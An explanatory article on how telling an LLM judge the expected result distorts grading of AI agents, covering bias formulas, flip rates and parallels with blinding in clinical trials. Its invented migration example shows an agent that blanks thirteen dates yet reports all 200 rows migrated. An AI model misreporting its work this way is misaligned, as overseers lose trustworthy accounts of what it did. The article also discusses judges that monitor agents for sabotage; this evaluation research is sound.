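# How telling an LLM judge the expected result distorts evaluations of AI agents

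## What an LLM judge is told about an agent's run

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads another AI system's output and gives a verdict or a score. Developers and researchers use LLM judges to grade AI agents on whether they finished a task, where they went wrong, and whether they misbehaved along the way. The judge's prompt often contains more than the grading rules. It may also state or imply how the run should have turned out, which can shift the verdict toward that result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that one false sentence about an earlier review overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. Depending on what the prompt leads the judge to expect, the distortion can raise or lower an agent's reported success rate, or raise the amount of misbehaviour that a study reports.

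### Agents, transcripts and verifiers

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, sometimes hundreds, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database connection. It issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the transcript, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace.

The transcript can differ from what actually happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

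When code can check the outcome of a run, a verifier can determine whether the agent succeeded. A verifier is a check independent of the judge, such as a test suite or a database query, that gives the true result. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent receives a real bug report, and its solution passes if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. Verifiers are cheap to run and give the same answer every time.

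Code-based checks can also reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. A check on the final state also doesn't cover how the agent got there, so an agent that copied a table perfectly after deleting the only backup would pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, therefore requires a judgement of which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it.

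People can make such judgements, and developers still calibrate other grading methods against theirs. But transcripts are now too numerous and too long for people to judge them all, and Brown and colleagues add that just understanding one often takes expertise in the field. Developers therefore use a language model, which can apply a loosely worded standard to thousands of runs. Its verdicts vary between repetitions, however, and somebody should check them against human ones.

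### Judges that read and judges that inspect

The simplest judge gets only text. Microsoft's *Grader* documents one such tool, which turns the transcript into a readable timeline and sends it to the judge with a rubric, a list of points to score. For very long runs, the timeline keeps only the beginning and end. The judge returns a score and a reason for each point. The default rubric covers task completion, correctness and quality, and a user can replace it with a single question such as "Did the agent produce working unit tests?"

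You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this arrangement as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the material under judgement, $C$ is everything else that the judge receives, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. For an agent's run, $x$ is the transcript and $C$ is the judge prompt: instructions, criteria, labels, notes. The decisive evidence may lie in neither. If an agent reports that it copied 200 rows, the report is in $x$ and the rows are somewhere else.

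A tool-using judge can go and look. It has the transcript too, but it can also query the database, open files or run code in the environment that the agent left behind. In the survey's notation the judge starts from a state $s_0$, which holds $x$ and any initial context, and then repeats a loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the check the judge chooses under its policy $\pi$ (for example, counting the rows), $o_t$ is the check's result, and $u$ adds that result to what the judge already has. After the last check, the judge derives its verdict from the final state, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

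Several recent benchmarks use judges of this kind. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) opens each file the agent produced, compares it with the specification, and follows up on suspicious passages in the transcript. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) instructs its judge to base every verdict on files it has inspected, to list the paths it checked, and to fail any point for which it cannot find enough evidence.

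Access to tools does help judges. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, ran the same models with and without tools on 516 labelled transcripts from 155 tasks. With tools, GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both passing failures and failing successes. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are probably out of date, but the comparison within each model is still useful. Gains were less even in a study by You and colleagues, which used benchmarks where the judge predicts which of two answers people would prefer and often has nothing to inspect.

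A judge's prompt may still bias its verdict even when the judge can query the database. The prompt's contents are already in $s_0$ before the first query, so they can affect which checks the judge runs and how it reads the results.

### Two prompts for one run

Brown and colleagues illustrate their paper with a database migration of 200 rows, and an invented run along the same lines shows what a prompt can do. An agent has to copy a customer table of 200 rows into a new database. Its script stops at thirteen rows whose dates it cannot parse. The agent edits the script so that it writes a blank wherever a date causes trouble, runs it again without errors, and reports that all 200 rows are in place. Here is a first judge prompt:

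> Review this run. It is a success if the new table contains all 200 rows with every field unchanged. Answer PASS or FAIL and give your reason.

And a second:

> Review this run. It is a success if the new table contains all 200 rows with every field unchanged. This agent was trained to complete such tasks and is expected to succeed. Answer PASS or FAIL and give your reason.

The sentence about 200 rows with every field unchanged is the criterion, which states what counts as success. The judge needs it because the transcript doesn't establish whether a row with a blank date counts as migrated, and without a criterion the judge has to make up its own standard. This run fails because the criterion includes "every field unchanged", but it would arguably pass if the criterion said only "all 200 rows".

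Loosely worded criteria cause trouble. In one case from Shi and colleagues, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each file behind. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the strict reading, which the verifier enforced, but then accepted the agent's looser reading as defensible. An experiment also supports explicit criteria. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied four inputs to a judge that was looking for errors in text. Stating the requirements cut false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input, although the whole gain in errors found came from showing the judge the source text.

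The second prompt's extra sentence is a disclosure, meaning a statement in the judge prompt of how the run turned out or how somebody expects it to turn out. The thirteen dates are blank under either prompt, but the disclosure changes how the judge interprets doubtful evidence. A judge that only reads the transcript now has a reason to suppose that the edit to the script was a sensible repair. A judge that uses tools might count the rows, get 200, and stop without comparing the fields. If the disclosure were instead "this agent was trained to sabotage such tasks", the same blanks would start to look deliberate.

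An evaluation is meant to find out how often an agent succeeds. If the judge uses the expected success rate to decide unclear runs, the measured rate partly reflects that expectation, even when the expectation is correct. The result is worse when the expectation is only the developer's hope. A track record does help in guessing the outcome of a single run, since PASS is the better guess on an unclear transcript if agents like this one succeed nine times in ten.

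A judge that has the criterion and the evidence but no disclosure is called blind, like a doctor in a clinical trial who assesses patients without knowing which of them got the drug. Kumar and colleagues instead call a judge blind when it cannot see the source material that an answer had to respect. Such a judge lacks evidence, which is never desirable.

### The forms a disclosure takes

Few disclosures are as blunt as the sentence in the second prompt. Brown and colleagues observe that a judge in deployment rarely receives a clean task: the prompt usually carries some context about the run already, mostly well meant. The common forms, with invented wording where no source appears, are these:

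- An expected-outcome field: "Expected outcome: the agent completes the migration."
- An expected score range, such as the "Expected Intent: 4-5" that a judge received in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026).
- A label for the experimental condition: "Condition: sabotage-trained."
- The researcher's hypothesis: "We predict that agents under time pressure skip the field check."
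- An earlier reviewer's verdict, as when Brown and colleagues told judges that a domain expert had found requirements "UNMET".
- An earlier score left in the prompt from a previous round, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) imitated with random numbers.

The expected-outcome field is the hardest to police because it has a proper use. OpenSearch, a maker of search and monitoring software, passes "expected outcomes" from the test case to the judge along with the transcript. UiPath, an automation company, has a field called "expected_agent_behavior". The templates of AgentEvals, an evaluation framework, use "expected_outcome" for success criteria in ordinary language and a separate "note" field for context specific to the test. These fields are meant for criteria, but someone who is in a hurry or has already watched the agent fail can enter a prediction, such as "the agent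 will probably blank the dates", and the software will pass that on too.

A workable test for each sentence given to the judge is whether the agent's run could prove it wrong. "The agent is expected to succeed" fails this test because the expectation can turn out to be mistaken. "Success means 200 rows with every field unchanged" passes, since a run can fall short of that standard without making it false. Condition labels also pass, because an agent may really have had sabotage training whatever it did with the table. For labels, the better question is whether the judge needs them to apply the criterion, and here it plainly doesn't.

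Reference answers are a borderline case. For the migration, the reference might be a copy of the 200 correct rows. If the judge compares the agent's table with that copy, the reference is a very exact criterion and contains no information about what the agent did. Strands Agents' *Output Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building agents, has a similar option that gives the judge both the actual and the expected state of the environment. The same rows become a disclosure if the prompt presents them as the agent's own result ("final table: 200 rows, all dates intact"), because the judge is then given the result it was supposed to determine by comparing the tables.

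Even a properly labelled reference works as a criterion only where there is roughly one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Judges also do not reliably follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones, and grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on what they had learned in training instead.

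Two other faults are easy to confuse with disclosure. The first is leaking the answer to the agent, for instance by leaving the correct table in its working folder. The final rows are then correct and the judge can pass them without error, but the pass is poor evidence of the agent's skill. The second is telling the judge what will follow from its verdict. In *Context Over Content* (2026), the prompt gave retraining, decommissioning or deployment as possible consequences. This puts pressure on the verdict but gives no hint of how the run went.

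## How a disclosed result changes the reported score

Suppose the migration agent attempts 1,000 tasks like the one above and really completes 400 of them, so its true success rate $p$ is 0.40. An LLM judge reads all 1,000 transcripts, and the developer reports the share that it passes. Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. The true-pass rate $s$ is the share of real successes that it passes, and the false-pass rate $f$ is the share of real failures that it passes. The reported rate $r$ includes passes from both groups:

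$$r = p \cdot s + (1-p) \cdot f$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this relation from older statistics on imperfect screening tests, where $s$ is the test's sensitivity and $1-f$ is its specificity. In the paper's extreme case, the judge passes everything, so $s$ and $f$ are both 1 and the reported score is 100% whatever the agent did.

A blind judge with $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.10$ passes 360 of the 400 successes and 60 of the 600 failures, so the developer reports 42%. Suppose the developer then adds a sentence to the judge prompt saying that this agent should succeed, and $s$ rises to 0.95 and $f$ to 0.25. The false-pass rate has more room to rise because the blind judge already passes 90% of successes. The judge now passes 380 successes and 150 failures, so the developer reports 53% on the same 1,000 transcripts. The 11 extra points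 are inflation, meaning the part of a reported score, or of a reported difference between scores, that the disclosure produced. The blind judge's score was already 2 points above the true 40%, but that is ordinary judge error.

These rates are invented, and extra text in a prompt may have no effect on a judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges a coding agent's patch, either alone or with the agent's closing message. The message changed the judges' acceptance of failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Only experiments can establish how much a given disclosure changes $s$ and $f$.

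### Weak agents gain the most

If a disclosure changes the two rates by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$, the inflation is $p \cdot \Delta s + (1-p) \cdot \Delta f$. With the numbers above, the inflation is $0.15 - 0.10p$, which shrinks as the agent improves.

| True success rate | Blind judge | Judge told to expect success | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 32% | 14 points |
| 40% | 42% | 53% | 11 points |
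| 60% | 58% | 67% | 9 points |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 6 points |

This pattern is awkward for a developer who wants to identify bad agents. An agent that never succeeds would still score 25%, because its reported rate is $f$.

The table also shows that even a blind judge scores weak agents too high and strong ones too low. Lee and colleagues derive the point where the two errors cancel, which in the notation here is $p = f/(f + 1 - s)$. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The point is 50% for the blind judge and rises to 83% with the disclosure, so the score is then too high for most agents.

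A prediction of failure lowers the reported score instead. If it lowered $s$ to 0.75 and $f$ to 0.05, the agent with a true rate of 40% would score 33%.

The formula also applies when the judge is looking for misbehaviour. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it with failures as the positive cases. For misbehaviour, $p$ is the true rate of misbehaviour, $s$ is the share of misbehaving runs that the judge flags, and $f$ is the share of runs without misbehaviour that it flags. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of its runs, and a blind judge has $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.01$. The reported rate is 2.8%. A label such as "sabotage-trained" might raise $s$ to 0.95 and $f$ to 0.05, and the reported rate would then rise to 6.8%. False flags account for 4.9 of those 6.8 points, because 98% of the runs contain no misbehaviour. Studies of rare misbehaviour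 are therefore especially sensitive to a disclosure that makes the judge slightly more suspicious.

### Comparing two agents

Many evaluations compare agents, such as a new version with the old one, or a specially trained model with a control. Suppose agents A and B both succeed 40% of the time. The judge isn't told what result to expect for A, but its prompt for B includes the sentence about expected success. A scores 42% and B scores 53%, so B appears to lead by 11 points although the agents are equally good.

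Running more tasks makes the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. With 500 runs per agent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about 5 to 17 points. With 5,000 runs, it narrows to about 9 to 13.

Li gives the general decomposition. Let $s$ and $f$ be the blind judge's rates, and let the disclosure apply only to B:

$$r_B - r_A = (s-f)(p_B - p_A) + p_B \cdot \Delta s + (1-p_B) \cdot \Delta f$$

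The first term is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$, which statisticians call Youden's J and which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. The remaining terms are the inflation, which doesn't depend on A and can outweigh a real difference of the opposite sign. If A actually succeeds 50% of the time and B 40%, A scores 50% and B 53%. With these numbers, B can score higher even when its true success rate is more than 13 points lower.

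If both prompts include the same disclosure, two equally good agents get equal scores again. The scores themselves are still wrong, and the measured difference between two agents is $s-f$ times the true difference. Agents with true rates of 40% and 60% score 53% and 67%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 14 points, compared with 16 under the blind judge.

A shared bias cancels exactly if the judge marks every arm of a comparison down by the same amount. Researchers sometimes argue that a shared bias always drops out of a comparison entirely. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes this argument for a judge that scored images from eight experimental arms. A check against four human annotators, who didn't know which arm an image came from, found the judge's bias statistically indistinguishable across the arms. With pass/fail verdicts, however, the amount the judge marks an arm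 down depends on $p$, so a shared bias still distorts a real difference. The distortion can be large. In Li's comparisons of successive coding agents, the median value of $s-f$ was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge. At 0.19, a true difference of 20 points would appear as less than 4.

Equal error in both arms shrinks a real difference between them, but it can't reverse that difference or create a false one as long as $s$ exceeds $f$. Unequal error can do either, and disclosing the expected result in only one arm reliably produces it.

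Li found that a judge's error rate can differ widely between agents even when no result is disclosed. Across 35 coding agents, the false-pass rate of one judge, GPT-6 Sol, ranged from 2% to 69%. On retail conversations from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a check of the final database put GPT-4o 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-6 Sol put it 17.8 points above. Li attributes part of the reversal to Claude's habit of calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the policy in the judge prompt forbade but the database check ignored. A blind judge may therefore still favour one agent, because disclosure is only one cause of unequal error.

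*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to invert the formula to recover $p$ from a reported rate. The error rates used must fit the specific agent and judge prompt. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same error rates for two models can reverse the sign of their comparison.

### The case for letting the judge use the disclosure

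A judge that ignored good information would make avoidable mistakes, so moving toward the disclosed result is not always a fault, although we have treated it as one so far. Bayes' rule gives the weight that the judge should put on the disclosed result.

Suppose the judge's own reading of a transcript leaves odds of 3 to 1 that the run succeeded. An experienced reviewer, working separately, has reported that it failed. From her record, such a report is nine times as likely when a run has failed as when it has succeeded. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence:

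$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favor of failure, so the judge should answer FAIL. If it kept its first verdict in cases like this, it would be wrong three times in four. A changed verdict therefore does not by itself prove bias.

Brown and colleagues take a related position after their experiments with false review notes. They want a judge that can weigh context properly and argue against blinding it. They propose that the judge credit an earlier reviewer's verdict only when its own investigation confirms it. This is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which the reviewer's verdict counts even if the judge finds nothing to support it.

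The calculation depends on the report being reliable and on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the judge's. Many disclosures meet neither condition. If a developer discloses the result they hope for, there is no record of how often such hopes have been correct. A second model that read the same misleading transcript may have made the same mistake as the judge.

The judge should also weight a disclosed result in proportion to its source's reliability. If the judge's own evidence had favoured success by 99 to 1, the reviewer's report would have reduced those odds to 11 to 1, and the verdict should have stayed PASS. Brown and colleagues report a case in which the verdict changed despite strong evidence of success. Without a note, the judge checked a migrated database and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a false note that an expert had found the run to be a failure, it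 made similar checks and wrote that the evidence pointed strongly to success, but failed the run with a confidence of 0.70. If those confidences are read as probabilities, the judge treated the expert's finding as evidence of about 230 to 1 for failure, and few reviewers of agent transcripts are reliable enough to justify that weight.

### Why the verdict is then poor evidence

Even a judge that weighs all the evidence correctly can make an evaluation miss a drop in an agent's performance. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90% of its runs so far, and each transcript points to the right result only 75% of the time. A judge that knows this track record starts with odds of 9 to 1 for success. A transcript that points to failure lowers the odds only to 3 to 1, so the judge passes every run. It is right 90% of the time, while a blind judge is right 75% of the time. If an update then cuts the agent's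 true success rate to 50%, the judge that knows the old track record still passes every run, and the reported rate stays at 100%. The blind judge was less accurate on individual runs before the update, but its reported rate falls from 70% to 50%, which reveals the decline.

The second difficulty is double counting. Say a researcher tells the judge that a reviewer reported failure, gets FAIL back, and writes that an LLM judge confirmed the review. From a blind judge with $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.10$, a FAIL is nine times as likely on a failed run as on a successful one. If the reviewer's report is equally strong evidence and the two make independent errors, together they move even odds to 81 to 1 for failure. But a judge that repeats the report it receives would answer FAIL whether or not the run failed, so its verdict adds no evidence and the odds remain 9 to 1.

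A verdict from a judge that was told the expected result can be worse than no verdict. In the Bayes example, the judge read the transcript as favouring success and answered FAIL only because of the reviewer's report. That verdict would appear in the paper as support for the reviewer, even though the judge's own reading counted against her. Readers can't tell from the word FAIL whether the judge based it on the transcript or the report.

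The example with 1,000 runs shows a milder version of the same loss. A PASS from the blind judge multiplies the odds of success by $s/f = 9$, while a PASS from the judge with the disclosure multiplies them by 3.8. Of the runs that the blind judge passes, 86% really succeeded, compared with 72% for the judge with the disclosure.

A researcher can keep the reviewer's report separate from the judge's verdict by collecting the verdict blind and combining the two afterwards. This preserves the information in the report, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the judge or the researcher does the multiplication.

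The problem is clearest when the judge prompt discloses the same score the researcher will compare the result with. Suppose people average 4, a model's answers deserve a 2, and the prompt gives 4 as the expected score. If the judge shifts its score a quarter of the way toward 4, the model gets 2.5 and its gap to the human average shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. If the judge shifts all the way, the gap disappears, however bad the answers were. The prompt then causes part of the agreement with the human average, which is why *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* describes one of its own comparisons as "partly circular".

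If telling a judge the expected result pulls its scores toward that result and a gap remains, the true gap is probably larger than the reported one. A match, however, might come from the prompt alone. Similarly, if the judge has read the researcher's hypothesis, a result against it is still fairly good evidence, but a result in its favour needs to be repeated with a judge that has not seen the hypothesis.

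### Verdict shift and flip rates

To detect this distortion, a researcher can have the LLM judge evaluate the same transcripts twice, once without the disclosure and once with it. The verdict shift is the change in the share of positive verdicts, which is 11 points in the example with 1,000 runs. The researcher can measure it without knowing which runs really succeeded. If every run of one agent carried the disclosure, the verdict shift equals the inflation of that agent's score. When two agents are compared, the disclosure changes the difference between their scores by one agent's shift minus the other's. The agents with true rates of 40% and 60% have shifts of 11 and 9 points, so the gap between their scores shrinks by 2 points.

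A shift doesn't show whether the verdicts got better or worse. For that, the researcher needs a verifier. Brown and colleagues define two rates:

- The harmful flip rate is the share of verdicts that the judge got right without the disclosure and gets wrong with it, out of all those it got right without it.
- The helpful flip rate is the share that it got wrong without the disclosure and gets right with it, out of all those it got wrong without it.

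These rates have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, each judge gave verdicts on about 980 runs and then judged them again with a note that contradicted its first verdict. Adding up their counts over five datasets gives the following for two of the judges:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the note | 731 | 747 |
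| Of these, wrong with it | 78 (11%) | 287 (38%) |
| Wrong without the note | 247 | 232 |
| Of these, right with it | 81 (33%) | 150 (65%) |
| Accuracy without and with the note | 74.7%, 75.1% | 76.3%, 62.3% |

Opus 4.7's helpful flip rate was much higher than its harmful flip rate, but its accuracy still fell by 14 points because it started with over three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The note changed Sonnet 4.6's verdict on 159 runs, but the helpful and harmful flips almost exactly cancelled, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the effect.

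The verdict shift can hide flips in the same way. If a note moves 10 runs from PASS to FAIL and another 10 from FAIL to PASS, the share of passes doesn't change. This is unlikely when every prompt predicts success, because nearly all the flips then go one way. It is a real risk when the disclosed result differs from run to run, as it does when each prompt includes a human reviewer's earlier verdict.

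Some flips would also have happened without any disclosure. When Li sent judges the same patches again with an unchanged prompt, 8% to 12% of the verdicts changed. Brown and colleagues reduce this noise by taking the majority of three verdicts with the note and the majority of three without it. A flip rate based on single verdicts means little until researchers compare it with how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

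## Human raters who know what to expect

Researchers developed blinding for people, whose judgements can also shift toward a result they expect. Medicine had accepted blinding as a principle by around 1950. But Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether experimenters can get the data they expect from their subjects. They ran such a test on psychology students in a course on learning.

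The students ran rats through a maze. Some students believed their rats came from a "maze bright" strain, and others that theirs were "maze dull". All were ordinary laboratory rats, labelled at random, but those labelled "bright" scored better. According to *What Could a Lab Rat Teach You About Leadership*, a retelling in the trade magazine Call Centre Helper, they also seemed easier to handle and more fun to pet.

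The expectation could therefore have affected the scores in two ways. A student who expected a clever rat might have counted a doubtful run as correct. The student might also have handled the rat more gently, and a calmer rat may really learn the maze faster. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. If someone who didn't know the labels had scored a film of the runs, any difference that remained would have been a real difference between the rats.

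An LLM judge that reads a finished transcript can't change the agent's behaviour, but a language model that interacts with the agent during the test can let its expectations affect how it treats the agent. For instance, a model that plays the customer might give more help to an agent that its prompt describes as weak.

Evidence that experimenters influence their subjects is also less consistent than the rat experiment suggests. In another experiment, Rosenthal and Fode told experimenters what average rating to expect, then had them ask people to rate neutral photographs of faces for success or failure. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups repeat this experiment with different expectations and found no effect.

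### The same animals scored twice

Observers can't affect an animal on film, so handling can't explain differences in how they score a recording. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) trained veterinary students to score animal behaviour and then showed them the same recordings twice, slightly altered the second time so that the students wouldn't recognise them. They gave the students correct information about the animals' circumstances for one version and false information for the other.

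In all three trials, students scored the animals in line with what they had been told. They recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs when they thought the pigs had been bred for good social behaviour. They gave cattle higher panting scores when they thought the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens when they believed the farm was organic rather than conventional.

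None of this information included a score. The students had to work out what an organic farm implied, and the size of the bias in the hen trial was related to their own opinions about hen welfare on the two kinds of farm. The effect of a label such as "sabotage-trained" in a judge prompt may similarly depend on what the judge associates with it.

Neither viewing was blind, however. The experiment compares scores given with correct and false information, so it can't show whether the correct information also biased the scores. A student who correctly believed that the hens lived on a conventional farm may have scored them too harshly. The researchers would have needed a third viewing, with no information about the farm, to check for this.

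### Two assessors in one clinical trial

Some clinical trials use two assessors for the same outcome, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed, and found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients.

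Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the assessors by their odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, and a value below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times that of the blinded assessors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The researchers describe this as an exaggeration of 36%.

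For example, if blinded assessors record failures in 30 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls, the odds ratio is 0.43. A 36% exaggeration lowers it to 0.27, the ratio unblinded assessors would produce by recording about 22 failures among the treated patients and still 50 among the controls.

In the real trials, unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors toward both groups, recording 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. If they had been equally lenient toward both, the comparison would have been much less biased. Likewise, an LLM judge's leniency biases a comparison of two agents much less when it applies equally to both.

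The bias occurred even though blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on most patients, with a median of 78% in the 12 trials that had data on this. Changing the assessments of a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to remove the bias. In a multiple sclerosis trial with 140 patients, changing the assessments of two patients was enough. An LLM judge that agrees with human graders on most runs can therefore still have a bias large enough to matter.

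The bias didn't always favour the new treatment. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic about it in 15 of the 21 trials, and the ratios in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared a new oral drug for an eye infection with the intravenous version of the same substance, unblinded assessments strongly favoured the intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think the bias there was probably against the new drug, presumably because assessors expected the intravenous version to do better.

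Results for other kinds of outcome are similar. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales. For outcomes that measure the time until an event, hazard ratios (which compare how quickly events occur in two groups) were 0.73 times as large with unblinded assessors as with blinded ones.

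### Why comparisons between trials disagree

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues found, to their surprise, no average difference in reported benefits between trials with unblinded assessors and trials without them. If unblinded assessors exaggerate as much as described above, trials that use them should report larger benefits. Hróbjartsson also co-wrote this study, which is known as MetaBLIND.

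The study covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combines trials of similar treatments. Within each meta-analysis, Moustgaard and colleagues compared the trials that used blinding with those that didn't, then averaged the differences. The comparison for assessors of subjective outcomes used 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses and gave a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). An average exaggeration of 36% is very hard to reconcile with these data. The bias didn't appear in the most subjective outcomes either, where the ratio was 1.10, although the interval was wide.

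Other comparisons of this kind gave similar results. Page and colleagues pooled four earlier studies, which mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and got 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) covered 858 trials that recorded the harms of drugs and got 1.00 for unblinded assessors. It found a difference for trials with unblinded patients or care providers, so the method can detect some effects of this kind.

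Trials with and without blinding also differ in other ways, so comparing them can miss the bias. Suppose strict trials of a drug blind their assessors and report an odds ratio of 0.60. Looser trials admit patients who often skip doses, so the drug helps them less, and blinded assessors would find an odds ratio of 0.75. If the looser trials use unblinded assessors whose exaggeration lowers the odds ratio by 20%, they also report 0.60, and the comparison shows no bias.

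Moustgaard and colleagues mention this possibility, but there is evidence against relying on it too heavily. They normally expect other flaws in unblinded trials to add to the apparent effect of missing blinding, not hide it. Adjusting separately for trial size, missing data and concealment of treatment assignment barely changed the result. Selection is also a problem, because the study included only meta-analyses with both blinded and unblinded trials, which leaves out fields where everyone blinds because they consider it essential.

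Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor within one trial removes most of these differences, since both assess the same patients after the same treatment. This gives much better evidence that knowing the treatment changes the assessment. But such trials are rare and may not be typical, and the two assessors can still differ in more than what they know. In one trial of a treatment for facial folds, the unblinded clinician examined patients in person while the blinded evaluators used photographs. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked 21 trials for five such problems and found at least one in every trial, although these problems didn't clearly affect the results.

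Both findings may also be right. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that their average mixes trials with neutral assessors and trials whose assessors had strong expectations. If most unblinded assessors in ordinary trials are fairly neutral, the average bias across medicine could be small even though some trials are badly biased. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues still described the evidence as inconsistent in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023). Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep blinding where it is feasible.

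### People who rate language models

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested expectations about language models themselves. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, they saw a web page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page about the model they would use, a third read about a stronger model, and the rest read about a weaker one.

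The descriptions affected participants' ratings before anyone had typed a prompt. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, those who expected the stronger model averaged 5.46, against 4.79 for those who expected the weaker one. Everyone then worked with their model on an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms. Their ratings moved toward the models' actual performance, but the gap didn't fully close.

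GPT-5 scored the participants' work. The scores rose with the real capability of the model they had used, and the description had no detectable effect on them. The scores also did not predict how much participants changed their ratings of the model after using it. Those changes correlated with whether the model had met expectations and how much confidence the participants had gained.

The evidence about the description is stronger than the evidence about performance. Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, so they can attribute the initial gap to the descriptions. They found no link between performance and ratings, but that result is only correlational, and the measure of performance was noisy. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with human scores, about the same as between two human raters. That much noise could easily hide a modest link.

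As with the rats, the expectation also changed how people treated what they were rating. On the acronym task, participants who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages and submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording, so the conversations being rated also differed. But the quality of the finished work didn't detectably depend on how the model was described, so better work is unlikely to explain their higher ratings.

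The study also used an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sorted the participants' messages into collaborative and directive ones without being told which description each person had read. Its agreement with human annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Morabito and colleagues argue that its errors should still fall equally on all groups, which would only shrink the differences between them. They leave open whether an LLM judge's scores would change if it were told which model had produced an output.

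### What carries over to LLM judges

The design, in which assessors with different information score the same material, works well for LLM judges and is even easier to apply to them than to people. Tuyttens and colleagues had to disguise their recordings, but an LLM judge can receive an identical transcript in a new session with no memory of the first. The same model can also serve as both the blind and the informed assessor, whereas most clinical trials need different people. Comparing published benchmarks that blind their judges with benchmarks that don't would have the same weakness as MetaBLIND, because the agents, tasks and judges would also differ.

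The bias may have a different cause in LLM judges. Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute the bias in trials to the assessors' predispositions, such as hope for a new treatment. An LLM judge has no career that depends on the result, and it receives the disclosure as text in the same prompt as the criterion. It might treat that text as evidence or follow it as an instruction. We can't learn which from human studies, so they are also a poor guide to which wording biases the judge most or whether a warning would help.

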